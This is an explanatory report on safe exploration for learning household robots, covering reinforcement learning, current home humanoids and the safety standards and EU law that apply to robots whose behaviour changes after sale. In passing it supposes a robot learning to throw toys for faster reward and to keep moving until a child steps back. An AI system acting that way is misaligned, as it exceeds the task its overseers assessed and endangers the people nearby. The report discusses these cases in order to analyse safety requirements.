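# Safe exploration requirements for learning robots in ordinary households

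## Household robots that learn, and why exploration is a safety problem

A household robot is a machine that does physical work in a home without a person steering every movement. Most household robots in use are vacuum cleaners. A newer kind has arms and hands, and its makers want it to fold laundry, unload dishwashers and pick up toys. Engineers cannot write out the movements for these chores in advance because cupboards, crockery and clutter differ from home to home. The makers therefore use machine learning, which means the robot learns its behaviour from data and practice, and that behaviour can keep changing after the sale.

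Testing one toaster in a laboratory shows how the toasters in the shop will behave for years, but a learning robot may act differently in its second year from how it acted when someone judged it safe. If it learns by trying things out, it will do some of this near children, pets or breakable objects. Safe exploration means staying within stated safety limits during learning as well as afterwards. Anyone who designs or approves such a robot must decide what those limits are and which established safety methods can still enforce them once its behaviour changes.

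### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning means learning by trying actions and favouring those that earn more of a numerical reward. For example, a robot might have to move drinking glasses from a dishwasher to a shelf. At each moment, the readings from its cameras and joints make up the state. The robot picks an action, such as closing its fingers with a certain force, and then receives a reward. The designers might set the reward at +1 for a glass standing on the shelf, 0 for a glass that slips back into the rack and −10 for a glass that breaks.

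The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected total of future rewards. Researchers usually write that total as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can grip a glass with a force of 5, 10 or 20 newtons. It has tried 5 newtons a dozen times, and half the glasses slipped, so it values that grip at 0.5. It has never tried the other two. If it always chose the best action it had tried, it would keep dropping half the glasses and never learn that 10 newtons holds nearly all of them. It therefore has to explore sometimes, which means taking actions whose results it does not yet know in order to learn from them.

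The simplest way to explore is to pick a random action with some small probability. If that probability is 2% and unloading a rack takes 500 decisions, the robot makes ten random moves per load on average. Better methods direct exploration towards actions whose value is most uncertain. This wastes fewer trials, but nobody has measured how much harm those actions can do. Sooner or later the robot grips a thin wine glass with 20 newtons of force. When the glass shatters, the algorithm is still working as designed, because the robot records a reward of −10 and lowers its estimate for that grip.

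A heavier penalty, say −1,000, would not stop the robot from breaking the first glass, because the robot learns about the penalty only by breaking one. It would just make the robot more reluctant to break a second.

### Why nobody can guarantee an untried action

Two kitchens can look identical to a robot's sensors even though the next glass it picks up can bear 20 newtons in one, and has a hairline crack and breaks at 15 in the other. If the robot's experience so far is also the same in both, a learning method that uses only that experience must treat the two glasses alike. If it is willing to try 20 newtons, it will break the cracked glass, and if it refuses, both glasses stay whole but it never learns what a 20-newton grip does. A better algorithm can't avoid this tradeoff, because the data don't show whether the glass is cracked.

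A guarantee therefore has to rest on prior knowledge, meaning information from outside the robot's own trials in that situation. Examples include a table of glass strengths, or a motor that cannot exceed 12 newtons whatever the policy commands, provided someone has established that 12 newtons is harmless. Designers also often assume that results change gradually, so that if 10 newtons went well, 11 probably will too. This is reasonable for a sponge but not for glass, which can withstand increasing force and then suddenly shatter. Any piece of prior knowledge could be false, and a safety assessor can ask for the evidence behind it.

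Reinforcement-learning researchers used the phrase "safe exploration" before it became a topic in AI safety. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defined exploration as safe if the robot can still return, with a probability the designer chooses, to the states it has left. One of the paper's tests used a simulated rover on Martian terrain, where the danger is getting stuck. A household robot that breaks a glass violates the same condition, because it cannot restore the glass.

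*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration among five practical research problems. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The paper also observes that engineers can often hard-code a ban on the few disasters they foresee, but that this gets harder as the robot's surroundings become more complicated. This is especially hard in a home, where engineers are more likely to foresee the socket than a cat asleep in the laundry basket.

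### What a home lacks

A traditional factory robot works behind a fence and stops when someone opens the gate. Only trained people go near it. A research laboratory may have no fence, but a researcher watches with a hand near the stop button, the drinking glasses are often plastic, and someone resets the scene after a failed attempt. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on these resets because it may need thousands of attempts from a similar starting point.

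A household robot may learn in a kitchen that is not fenced off from people and pets. The owner may have skimmed the manual, and the babysitter has not seen it. Toddlers and dogs cannot read a warning label, and a person with dementia may read it and forget. The room also does not reset between attempts. If the robot drops a glass at ten in the morning while the owner is at work, the broken glass is still on the floor when the robot tries again and when a child comes home from school.

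The rooms also keep changing. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, a demonstration by a Californian maker of humanoid robots, contrasts the living room with more structured commercial work: objects lie scattered unpredictably, furniture leaves only narrow paths, and the robot must handle things while it walks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) also holds that the main difficulty in robotics is coping with new settings and objects, more than achieving feats of agility. It introduces a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. According to *RDT2*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, most robot systems still work well only in the settings and on the hardware that their training covered.

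Safety testing can never cover every situation a household robot will meet. A grip that worked on a hundred glasses in a test kitchen is, strictly, untested on a new glass in somebody's home. A robot with a frozen policy does not explore, because it learns nothing from the results of its actions, but it can still take an action that nobody has tested under the conditions it faces.

### Three kinds of change after sale

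People use "learning" for several things that happen to a robot after purchase, and the differences matter for safety. The table separates them by where new behaviour is tried out and whether anyone can check it before the robot uses it around a family.

| Kind of change | What changes | Where the trying happens | Check before use at home | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping and tuning | A floor plan, forbidden areas, settings such as suction or cleaning order | Hardly any trying; the robot measures the home | The maker can test the range of settings before sale | Ordinary in robot vacuums |
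| Fleet learning | The policy, which the maker retrains on data from many robots and sends out as a software update | In simulation, in the maker's buildings, or in homes under a remote operator | The maker can test each update before release | The announced route for home humanoids |
| In-home learning | The policy, from the robot's own experience in the home where it works | In that home | None, unless the designer builds one in | Research |

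A robot vacuum that has stored the position of the stairs has adapted to the flat, but it still follows the movement rules it was sold with, and an engineer can list in advance what its settings allow. Fleet learning can change almost anything the robot does, but only in steps, at times the maker chooses, whereas in-home learning has no natural pause between changes. The European Union's Machinery Regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for behaviour shaped by machine learning, and lawyers dispute which of these changes the term covers.

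The best-documented home humanoid for sale is NEO, from the US company 1X. Early access costs $20,000, a subscription costs $499 a month, and 1X has promised the first shipments to homes for 2026. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reported that NEO has a soft body, moves slowly and runs for about four hours on a charge. Its hands have touch sensing and force control. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, argued that robots with such hardware still need reliable autonomy before they can take on everyday chores.

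1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), dated 30 April, stated that full-scale production had begun in Hayward, California, and that customers had booked 10,000 robots within five days of the launch the previous October. The robots then being produced were going first to 1X's own staff, who would test them at home. Some customers would receive theirs in 2026 and others later. Even if customer shipments began the next day, nobody outside the company could have had a production NEO at home for more than about seven months by early December, which would provide little evidence about rare accidents. Tesla is further behind. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reported that the company blames hands, durability and AI for the delay to its own humanoid.

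When 1X launched NEO, the trade publication The Robot Report described how the robot is meant to improve in the home. If it does not know a chore, the owner can book a remote operator at 1X, who guides it through the work while it learns. Its abilities are also meant to grow with each software update. Together, these amount to fleet learning. The operator's session involves little of the risky guessing of reinforcement learning, because a person who knows what a glass is chooses the movements. Owners can also mark areas where the robot may not go, which falls under mapping and tuning.

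A January 2026 press release from 1X announced that NEO was "starting to learn on its own", through a model that lets it generate and carry out actions in a great many situations. The robot can produce new movements this way without learning in the home, because its policy can remain exactly as 1X shipped it. Even so, it may do things in a kitchen that no tester has watched it do. The closest example of learning on the job is at 1X's own factory, where robots collect data and learn to stock parts for assembly workers, who are 1X employees. Neither 1X nor Figure has described a product that explores by trial and error in a customer's home and updates its own policy there.

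Figure keeps its exploration out of the home too. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and whole-body movement, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and by reinforcement learning in simulation, where a fall does no harm. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Engineers could read that code to look for dangerous cases, but they can't read a neural network that way, so safety depends more on testing and on limits outside the network.

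### How well a current robot copes with an unfamiliar home

The clearest recent measurement comes from Figure's next model, Helix 2.5. On 17 September 2026 Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there without new training. The three jobs were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that the robot, Figure 03, weighs 61 kg and can walk at 1.2 metres per second.

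*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the test's rules based on Figure's own account. An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the whole task, such as putting away all 13 to 15 toys in the living room, or folding the towels completely and putting them in the basket. If a person intervened even once for safety, the attempt failed. Figure used one fixed version of the model for each task and did not adjust it for any home. The robot had already practised the three tasks in other places with other objects, so the test measured whether its skills carried over to new ones.

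They carried over in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A comparison model with the same hardware and task data succeeded in 9%. (Fox gives 8%, but 9% fits the 522% improvement in the Chinese report.) The comparison model lacked only the earlier training on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday work, which Figure's *Introducing Index* put at more than 16 million uploads. Index is prior knowledge in the sense used above. People had already done the trial and error, and the robot drew on the results without breaking anything to get them. But this knowledge is statistical, and it raises the odds of success without ruling out any particular accident.

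The 56% success rate also measures usefulness more than safety. From the percentage alone, an assessor cannot tell how many of the 183 failures involved a toy left under the sofa and how many involved a person stepping in to prevent harm. Under the reported criteria, a run in which the robot scuffed a door frame could still count as a success. Unlike in a customer's home, staff reset the scene before every attempt and someone was on hand to intervene.

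More than four failures in ten attempts is too many for a robot that people pay to do housework. More human video may lower the failure rate, and 凤凰网 reports that success rose predictably as Figure added it. The other obvious remedy is to let the robot practise in the home, on the beds and towels it will handle, but it would then be exploring around people instead of in a simulator.

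## What robot and appliance safety standards require

Several safety standards cover household robots, and two technical reports deal with machine learning in machines. None of them sets requirements for a robot that changes its own policy after sale, so a maker seeking approval for a robot that practises in customers' homes has to combine documents written for machines whose behaviour stays within known limits.

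Representatives of industry, research, public administration and society write these standards, and companies apply them voluntarily, according to slides on robot safety from Fraunhofer IPA, a German manufacturing research institute. A standard gains legal weight when a law refers to it.

### Finding the standards that apply

Machinery standards come in three levels. The only type-A standard, ISO 12100 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives principles for all machines. Type-B standards each cover one aspect of safety, such as emergency stops or the reliability of control systems. Type-C standards each cover one kind of machine. A type-C standard takes precedence where it differs from a type-A or type-B standard, so an assessor should start with the type-C standard whose scope fits the robot, then consult the relevant type-B standards and ISO 12100.

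The safety standard for a home robot with arms is ISO 13482. The first edition dates from 2014, and a second is close to publication. ISO's draft for comment, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), leaves cleaning robots and lawnmowers to separate standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It also excludes toys, medical devices, flying and water-borne robots, and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h. A robot with several uses comes under the draft if any one of those uses does, so the draft covers a humanoid that vacuums and folds laundry, but not a robot that only vacuums.

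Usually more than one standard applies. An undated chart from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, pairs ISO 13482 with the US, Canadian and Japanese versions of IEC 60335-1, the general standard for household appliances. The draft second edition of ISO 13482 also lists IEC 60335-1 among the documents a maker needs in order to apply it.

Current safety standards fit humanoid robots poorly. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the robotics executive Melonie Wise explained that mobile factory robots stay safe mainly by keeping their distance and stopping when a person comes too close. A humanoid has to touch things to do its work. It also has to balance actively, so it may fall on someone if it loses power, whereas a wheeled robot normally stands still. Wise said that existing standards do not cover humanoids and that ISO is developing one, ISO 25785-1, for robots with actively controlled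 stability. Robotics 24/7's *IEEE releases ‘A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards’* describes a study by more than 70 specialists, who also concluded that humanoids operate outside current standards.

The draft of ISO 13482 would still apply to a home humanoid, since it covers stationary, mobile and wearable service robots. It has clauses on mechanical stability, instability in a collision and stability control. Wise's complaint seems to be the narrower one that nobody has yet written detailed requirements for a machine that must keep moving to stay upright.

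### ISO 12100 and the step that needs fixed behaviour

ISO 12100 sets out how to assess and reduce the risks of any machine. The designer of a robot that picks up toys from a living-room floor, for example, begins by determining the machine's limits, which ISO (2010) divides into use, space, time and other limits. Use limits cover the robot's purpose, the people who will be near it and foreseeable misuse. Space limits cover how far it can move and reach, and time limits cover its service life and how quickly its parts wear out.

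The designer next lists the hazards within those limits, such as the moving arm, which could strike a toddler who reaches for the same toy. The designer then estimates each risk from the severity of the possible harm and its probability. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event occurs and whether the person could avoid the harm. A toddler can do little to avoid a moving arm, which raises the estimated risk.

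If the risk is too high, the designer has to reduce it in a fixed order:

1. Change the design, for example by using a lighter arm and weaker motors.
2. Add safeguards, such as a sensor that stops the arm on contact.
3. Warn people about whatever risk remains.

The designer repeats the assessment after each change, because a protective measure can create a new hazard. For example, padding on the arm might leave a gap that traps fingers. Putting warnings last suits homes well, since warnings will not protect a toddler.

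A learning robot complicates the first step of the assessment. Suppose the robot discovers that it earns its reward faster by throwing toys into the box. The risk estimate for the moving arm may still be correct, but the designer assessed a robot that places toys, so throwing was outside the use limits and flying toys were never on the hazard list.

ISO addresses this problem in a six-page technical report, ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021). Its example is a laser cutting machine that removes cut parts from a metal sheet with suction cups and 180 pins. If a part jams, the machine tries another way of pushing it out. It records what worked, and other machines of the same type receive the result. ISO finds that this combination of exploration and fleet learning adds no new hazard, because guards keep people away from the cutting table. A household robot that tries different ways of lifting a toy has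 no such guard around it.

The report's other main example, which is closer to a home, compares two driverless factory trucks. One follows fixed routes, and the other uses AI to choose its own routes and speeds among people. The designer can determine the fixed-route truck's range of movement and contact with people in advance. The AI truck's movement varies within a set boundary, its contact with people inside that boundary is "undetermined", and its brake wear is only partly predictable. It may also move faster, change direction suddenly and travel through gaps that are too narrow. ISO's remedies are sensors that slow or stop the truck near people, and a speed low enough that contact does no harm.

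ISO concludes that its ordinary risk assessment procedure can completely address the risks of AI in machinery, but its report excludes AI designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects. It also excludes AI in safety systems, such as a learned detector that decides when to stop the machine. The conclusion therefore applies to a learning robot only if something other than the learned behavior keeps the robot within the limits that the designer assessed. For example, a robot can experiment with placing toys without invalidating the assessment if its arm physically cannot throw them, but if only its current policy prevents throwing, the assessment is valid only until that policy changes.

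Mapping and tuning stay within the assessed limits, and a maker can repeat the assessment before releasing a fleet update. When a robot learns in the home, the maker can't reassess it before each change in behavior, so fixed hardware or software must enforce the limits throughout.

ISO 12100 also does not cover harm to domestic animals, property or the environment, according to *Safety of machinery*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. A household robot that breaks glasses could therefore still comply with the standard, as long as nobody is hurt.

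The revision has moved slowly. Certifico, an Italian publisher of compliance guidance, reported in September 2026 that ISO's members had rejected two drafts and that voting on a third had closed on 15 September. DIN's description of the second draft lists additions on hygiene, cybersecurity and protection against corruption, but none on learning. According to ISO's *Safety of machinery — General principles for design*, the second draft would have absorbed two technical reports in the same series, but not the one on machine learning. ISO's advice on learning would therefore have stayed in a separate document with no binding requirements.

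### ISO 13482 for robots that share a home with people

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) is the edition in force. It covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots that support a person's body, and person carriers. A home humanoid that tidies and fetches is a mobile servant robot. The standard also covers uses in which the robot and a person touch. A companion report, BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-2*, explains how to apply the standard to all service robots and gives extra help to designers with little experience of risk assessment.

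*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a case study in responsible robotics, lists some of the hazards that the 2014 edition covers, including battery charging, robot motion, people's lack of awareness of the robot, and incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. The requirement on incorrect decisions is the closest the standard comes to a rule on learning. The designer must keep the risk from wrong decisions acceptable, either by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the effects of wrong ones.

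Only the second approach, limiting the damage, works well during exploration, when the robot cannot yet know the result of a grip. For instance, the designer can let the robot practise new grips only on plastic cups.

The 2014 edition is broader than ISO 12100 in that it counts domestic animals and property, where appropriate, among the "safety-related objects" that a designer must consider. It is weaker on collisions because, as ISO acknowledged, no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed when it was published.

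BSI's *Robotics*, a proposal on the website of the British standards body, explains why the committee wanted a new edition. In 2014 the market was young, and the standard's writers had little experience of service robots in use. They paid too little attention to the hazards specific to each type of robot. Some requirements also did not match the parts manufacturers could buy, which is a serious drawback when a safety function needs certified sensors and controllers.

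In June 2026, ISO listed the second edition as a final draft in the approval phase. ISO does not appear to have published it by early December, so the 2014 edition still applies. The 2024 draft drops person carriers, covers wearable robots in detail, and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts. It also covers professional service robots as well as those for personal use. The final wording may differ.

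The contents list of the version that ISO circulated gives a sense of the committee's priorities. "Autonomous decisions and actions" takes up about one page, wearable robots take up ten, and no heading mentions machine learning or changes to behaviour after sale. The clause on autonomous decisions follows the same order as ISO 12100, from safe design through safeguards to information for use, and ends with verification and validation. These steps check that the finished robot meets its requirements, but a robot that learns at home keeps changing its policy after they are done.

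The draft may protect pets and property less than the 2014 text does. Its scope is "limited primarily to human safety", and it omits the earlier sentence covering domestic animals and property. A manufacturer that wants to protect them should keep the 2014 wording in its own requirements, even if the final standard leaves it out.

The draft takes better account of vulnerable people than older machinery standards do. Some standards it cites give body measurements and approach speeds, which designers use to decide how far away a sensor must detect someone. A footnote tells designers to consider whether such figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children", but leaves them to find better figures.

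### Criticism of the revision

One criticism comes from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, who argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that "safety is not a fixed property of the machine alone". The robot's behaviour changes what people do, and their response changes what the robot senses and does next. A toddler who finds that the robot stops when touched may make a game of stopping it, and so spend more time within reach of its arms than its designers expected.

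Lee accepted that ISO 13482 recognises hazards such as unpredictability and wrong autonomous decisions, but objected that it contains no binding pass criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise between people and robots. Lee also did not think makers could avoid this problem by restricting where the robot works. Children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home, and a robot that is safe only without them would be of little use there.

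Lee also objected that older people, often the intended users of care robots, have no systematic place in the working groups, even though someone has to choose whose way of walking counts as normal when engineers set a robot's thresholds. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to support wellbeing, found a similar concern among members of the public, who wanted makers to test such robots on a diverse range of people. The study added that the 2014 edition does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety.

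ISO's committee does not appear to have replied in public, but its 2024 draft contradicts part of the criticism. The draft has a mandatory annex on how reliably safety functions must perform, verification requirements for many hazards, and an example of a test for braking distance. It also has a subclause on mental stress and a clause on people's awareness of robots. IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the interview therefore goes too far in describing the whole update as setting no limits and proposing no testing methods. Lee's narrower point still holds, because a braking test with a standard obstacle cannot show how a toddler will behave after a month with the robot.

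When a household robot learns, the robot and the people around it adapt to each other. A robot might learn that it finishes sooner if it keeps moving until a child steps back, and the child might learn to wait longer. A test of the robot alone on the day of sale would detect neither change. Research has not yet filled this gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, that fewer dealt with standards, and that standards lagged behind the technology.

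### Appliance standards and UL 3300

IEC 60335-1 covers the ordinary dangers of household appliances, such as electric shock, overheating, fire and moving parts. Its many second parts each adapt the general requirements to one type of product, such as vacuum cleaners (Part 2-2) or robotic lawnmowers (Part 2-107). A mower's main danger is its blade, so the requirements include sensors that stop the blade when someone lifts the machine.

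These standards work well for the adaptation now common in homes. A mower may learn the shape of the garden, but its blade must still stop when a child lifts the mower, and a tester can check this without examining its map. The general standard also requires software in protective circuits to detect faults such as corrupted memory. These software requirements suit a fixed program that an engineer can inspect. Appliance tests also cover a modest range of behaviour, because an appliance such as a vacuum cleaner cannot pick up a kettle.

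UL 3300, from the US safety organisation UL, applies more directly to the new home robots. It covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots in homes and in public places such as shops. Like the appliance standards, it addresses electrical, fire and mechanical dangers, but it is written for machines that move around people. A laboratory certifies a particular design, including the parts and software that its safety depends on. If the maker later changes any of those parts or that software, the original tests no longer fully cover the product.

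That is a strong reason to keep learned software separate from safety software. If a robot's stop function depended on the same neural network that folds the towels, every improvement in towel folding could require checking again that the robot stops for a child.

### Why a learned component struggles to earn a performance level

A safety function, such as stopping on contact, is a machine function whose failure would raise the risk of harm. ISO 13849-1, a type-B standard, grades the reliability of these functions using performance levels from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

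| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | About one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

The designer first works out which level a function requires. The draft of ISO 13482 bases this on the severity of the harm, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it. The designer then shows that the hardware reaches the level, using duplicate channels, automatic self-tests and failure rates for its parts. Failure rates don't cover design errors, so engineers usually guard against those with a strict development process, in which they write down exactly what the software must do and check the code against it.

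Guarding against faults and checking software against a written specification do not fit a neural network. A learned detector that stops the robot's arm when a person comes near might fail to recognise a toddler under a blanket, even though no part has broken and the computer has run the network correctly. Engineers also cannot check the network against a full specification, because nobody can specify what every toddler looks like to a camera. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers this kind of shortfall in a system that has no fault.

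Suppose the detector catches 99.99% of approaches, which would be an excellent result in a research paper, and someone approaches the moving arm once an hour. The detector misses one approach in 10,000, so the arm fails to stop about once every 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ times per hour. That is just outside even level a. To match level d, the detector could miss no more than about one approach in a million, a miss rate 100 times lower.

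Testing alone is a slow way to demonstrate such a rate. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a tester needs about three million hours without one. A hundred robots running day and night would take nearly three and a half years. Ten thousand robots working four hours a day would take only 75 days, but they would have to be in ordinary homes, which would make the families test subjects. If the network changed during the trial, the hours logged before the change would no longer count in full.

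In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, chief executive of the humanoid maker, makes the same distinction between a machine that is "clever on average" and one that is "safe in the worst case". His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the arithmetic supports the distinction. Figure's success rate in rented homes is an average, and even a rate of 99% would not establish a performance level.

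ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies uses of AI by how directly they affect the safety function. A learned detector belongs to the most demanding group if its output decides whether the robot's arm stops. A learned towel-folding policy belongs to the least demanding group if a separate system limits its movements and the policy cannot interfere with that system. The report also classifies AI technologies by whether existing safety standards or other known methods can provide enough evidence of their safety. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

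The usual solution is to leave the learned part without a performance level and add a conventional safety channel. For gripping, this could be a pair of force sensors connected to a simple controller. If either sensor reads above 12 newtons, or if their readings conflict, the controller stops the hand from closing further. Engineers can calculate the reliability of these few parts. The learned policy can then change every night without affecting the calculation, as long as it cannot alter the controller's settings and the maker's updates don't change the controller.

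Of the established methods, this one works best when a robot's behaviour changes after sale, but it protects only against what the channel measures. The force controller will not stop the robot from gently handing a child a bottle of bleach, and it cannot distinguish a cup of cold water from a cup of hot tea held over a sleeping dog. Stopping can also be dangerous if the robot is carrying a hot pan or balancing on two legs. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, researcher Alexander Robey says that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks, but recommends several layers of protection for robots with AI.

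### China's humanoid standards

China has moved faster than ISO on standards specifically for humanoids. Sina Tech's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reported in October that the State Administration for Market Regulation had approved the country's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements for areas such as the robot's body, system architecture, perception of its surroundings and decision-making. The sixth specifies a platform for testing humanoids in simulation, with a common structure and methods so that testers can reproduce each other's results.

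The simulation standard could be useful for fleet learning, because a maker could run each new version of a policy through the same scenes as the old one and check whether anything had become worse. The standard's value for household safety will depend on the scenes and on how accurately the simulator represents a slippery glass or a child who grabs the robot's arm. As Sina Tech describes them, the six standards mainly cover a humanoid's components and performance. Sina Tech mentions no requirements for learning after sale or for children or pets.

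### The standards compared

| Standard | Scope | Legal force | Treatment of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100:2010 | Risk assessment for all machines; excludes pets and property | Voluntary; lawmakers and other standards refer to it | None; the designer must set the machine's limits in advance |
| ISO/TR 22100-5:2021 | Machine learning in machinery | Guidance only | Accepts learning within set limits; excludes learning beyond them and AI in safety systems |
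| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots; includes pets and property where appropriate | Voluntary; the edition in force | Covers wrong autonomous decisions, but not changes to the policy |
| ISO 13482, second edition (from the 2024 draft) | Service robots for personal and professional use; primarily human safety | None until published, then voluntary | About one page on autonomous decisions; no heading on learning |
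| IEC 60335-1 with Parts 2-2 and 2-107 | Household appliances, including vacuum cleaners and robotic mowers | Voluntary; national versions exist in many countries | Requirements for protective software that suit a fixed program |
| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | Voluntary; used for certification in North America | Certification applies to the design that the laboratory examined |
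| ISO 13849-1:2023 | Reliability of safety functions in machines | Voluntary; ISO 13482 relies on it | Suits conventional safety channels; hard to apply to a neural network |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | AI in and around safety functions | Guidance only | Sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety |
| China's first six humanoid standards | Technical requirements and simulation testing for humanoids | National standards, in effect from 1 April 2027 | Cover decision-making and repeatable tests; no reported rule on learning after sale |

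## What product law requires of a robot that changes after sale

Makers can choose whether to follow a safety standard, but they must obey product law. In the European Union (EU), a maker has to show that a household robot is safe before selling it, although for most robots the maker does this itself, without an official inspection. In the United States, a maker generally needs no approval before sale, and federal safety law applies mainly after a danger is discovered.

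The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets the most detailed duties on learning. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Robots lawfully placed on the EU market before then can stay on sale under the old rules. The regulation is broader than ISO 12100 because it protects people and, where appropriate, domestic animals and property.

### Machine or household appliance

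A maker first has to work out whether the Machinery Regulation applies. A robot with motors and arms meets the definition of machinery, but the regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive. The Low Voltage Directive starts at 50 volts for alternating current and 75 volts for direct current, and many home robots run on batteries below those limits. The Radio Equipment Directive has no lower voltage limit, so it covers a robot with Wi-Fi whatever its battery. For a home robot with Wi-Fi, the exclusion therefore depends on whether the robot is a "household appliance", a term the regulation does not define.

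Some evidence favours treating a home robot as an appliance. The European Union explained in the regulation's preamble that other laws already cover household appliances, and gave washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. The European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive, which had a similar exclusion, described household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking. The guide included vacuum cleaners but not electric gardening machines. A robot sold to fold laundry and unload the dishwasher also does housekeeping.

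On the other hand, a humanoid that can do dozens of jobs has little in common with a washing machine. The preamble also cites machines that learn new actions and work in unstructured surroundings as a reason for updating the law. Under the old directive, the Commission listed the European version of ISO 13482 as a way to show compliance, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought personal care robots were not machinery. EU courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly.

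A robot vacuum is almost certainly an appliance, and a robotic mower is almost certainly machinery. For a home humanoid, the text can be read either way. The answer may depend largely on the use the maker describes, since a robot advertised for helping a person out of bed is harder to call an appliance than one advertised for laundry. Makers therefore have some power to choose their rules through marketing. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports in *Technical papers and news on CE marking* that the Commission published a new guide to the Radio Equipment Directive on 9 October 2026. A maker should check the guide before relying on the exclusion.

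### Duties on self-evolving behaviour

If the robot is machinery, the maker must carry out a risk assessment before sale, including hazards that the maker can foresee arising later from an "intended evolution" of the robot's behaviour. According to the preamble, the assessment should also address software updates that the maker foresees at the time of sale.

The regulation then sets requirements for the control system. The table applies the main ones to a robot that tidies toys.

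| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| The robot must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | If that space is the living room floor, learning must not lead the robot into the kitchen |
| Neither the robot nor its users may change settings or rules in a way that could create danger, including while it learns | Practice with heavy toys must not raise the limit on grip force |
| Safety software must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must last one year | The record shows why the arm did or did not stop when a child approached |
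| A log must show interventions and each version of the safety software for five years after its upload | An inspector can find out which version was running on the day of an accident |
| It must be possible at all times to correct the robot so that it stays safe | The maker can restore an earlier policy if practice has made the robot rougher |

All of these except the second and fourth apply specifically to machines that have self-evolving behaviour and can work with varying levels of autonomy. Makers keep the records only to prove compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so an injured family has no right under the regulation to see them.

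These rules allow a robot to explore within a boundary that the maker has assessed. A robot may try different ways of lifting a toy, but the maker must be able to show in advance that no permitted attempt takes the robot outside its task and movement space. The regulation does not specify how narrowly to draw that space. A maker could define it as "all housework, in every room", but would then have to assess the hazards from the stove, the stairs and the bleach under the sink before selling any robots. A narrow definition makes the assessment manageable but leaves less for the robot to learn.

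The phrase "intended evolution" is a weak point because the maker of a robot that taught itself to throw toys into the box could argue that it never intended the throwing and so had no duty to assess it. That argument probably fails, because the regulation separately requires makers to limit the robot's tasks and to prevent hazards from errors in control logic. Designers must also pay particular attention to ensuring that nothing the machine holds can fall or fly off. Taken literally, this instruction would make it hard to justify letting a robot learn to grip glasses by dropping a few. However, if the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the regulation requires the design to come as close to it as possible.

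Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also respond appropriately to people and communicate its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why". This would help an adult about to step into the path of the robot's arm, but not a two-year-old.

### When a third party must check the robot

The maker of an ordinary machine assesses it, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. For certain categories, an independent testing organisation called a notified body must take part. These categories include safety components, and systems built into machinery, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

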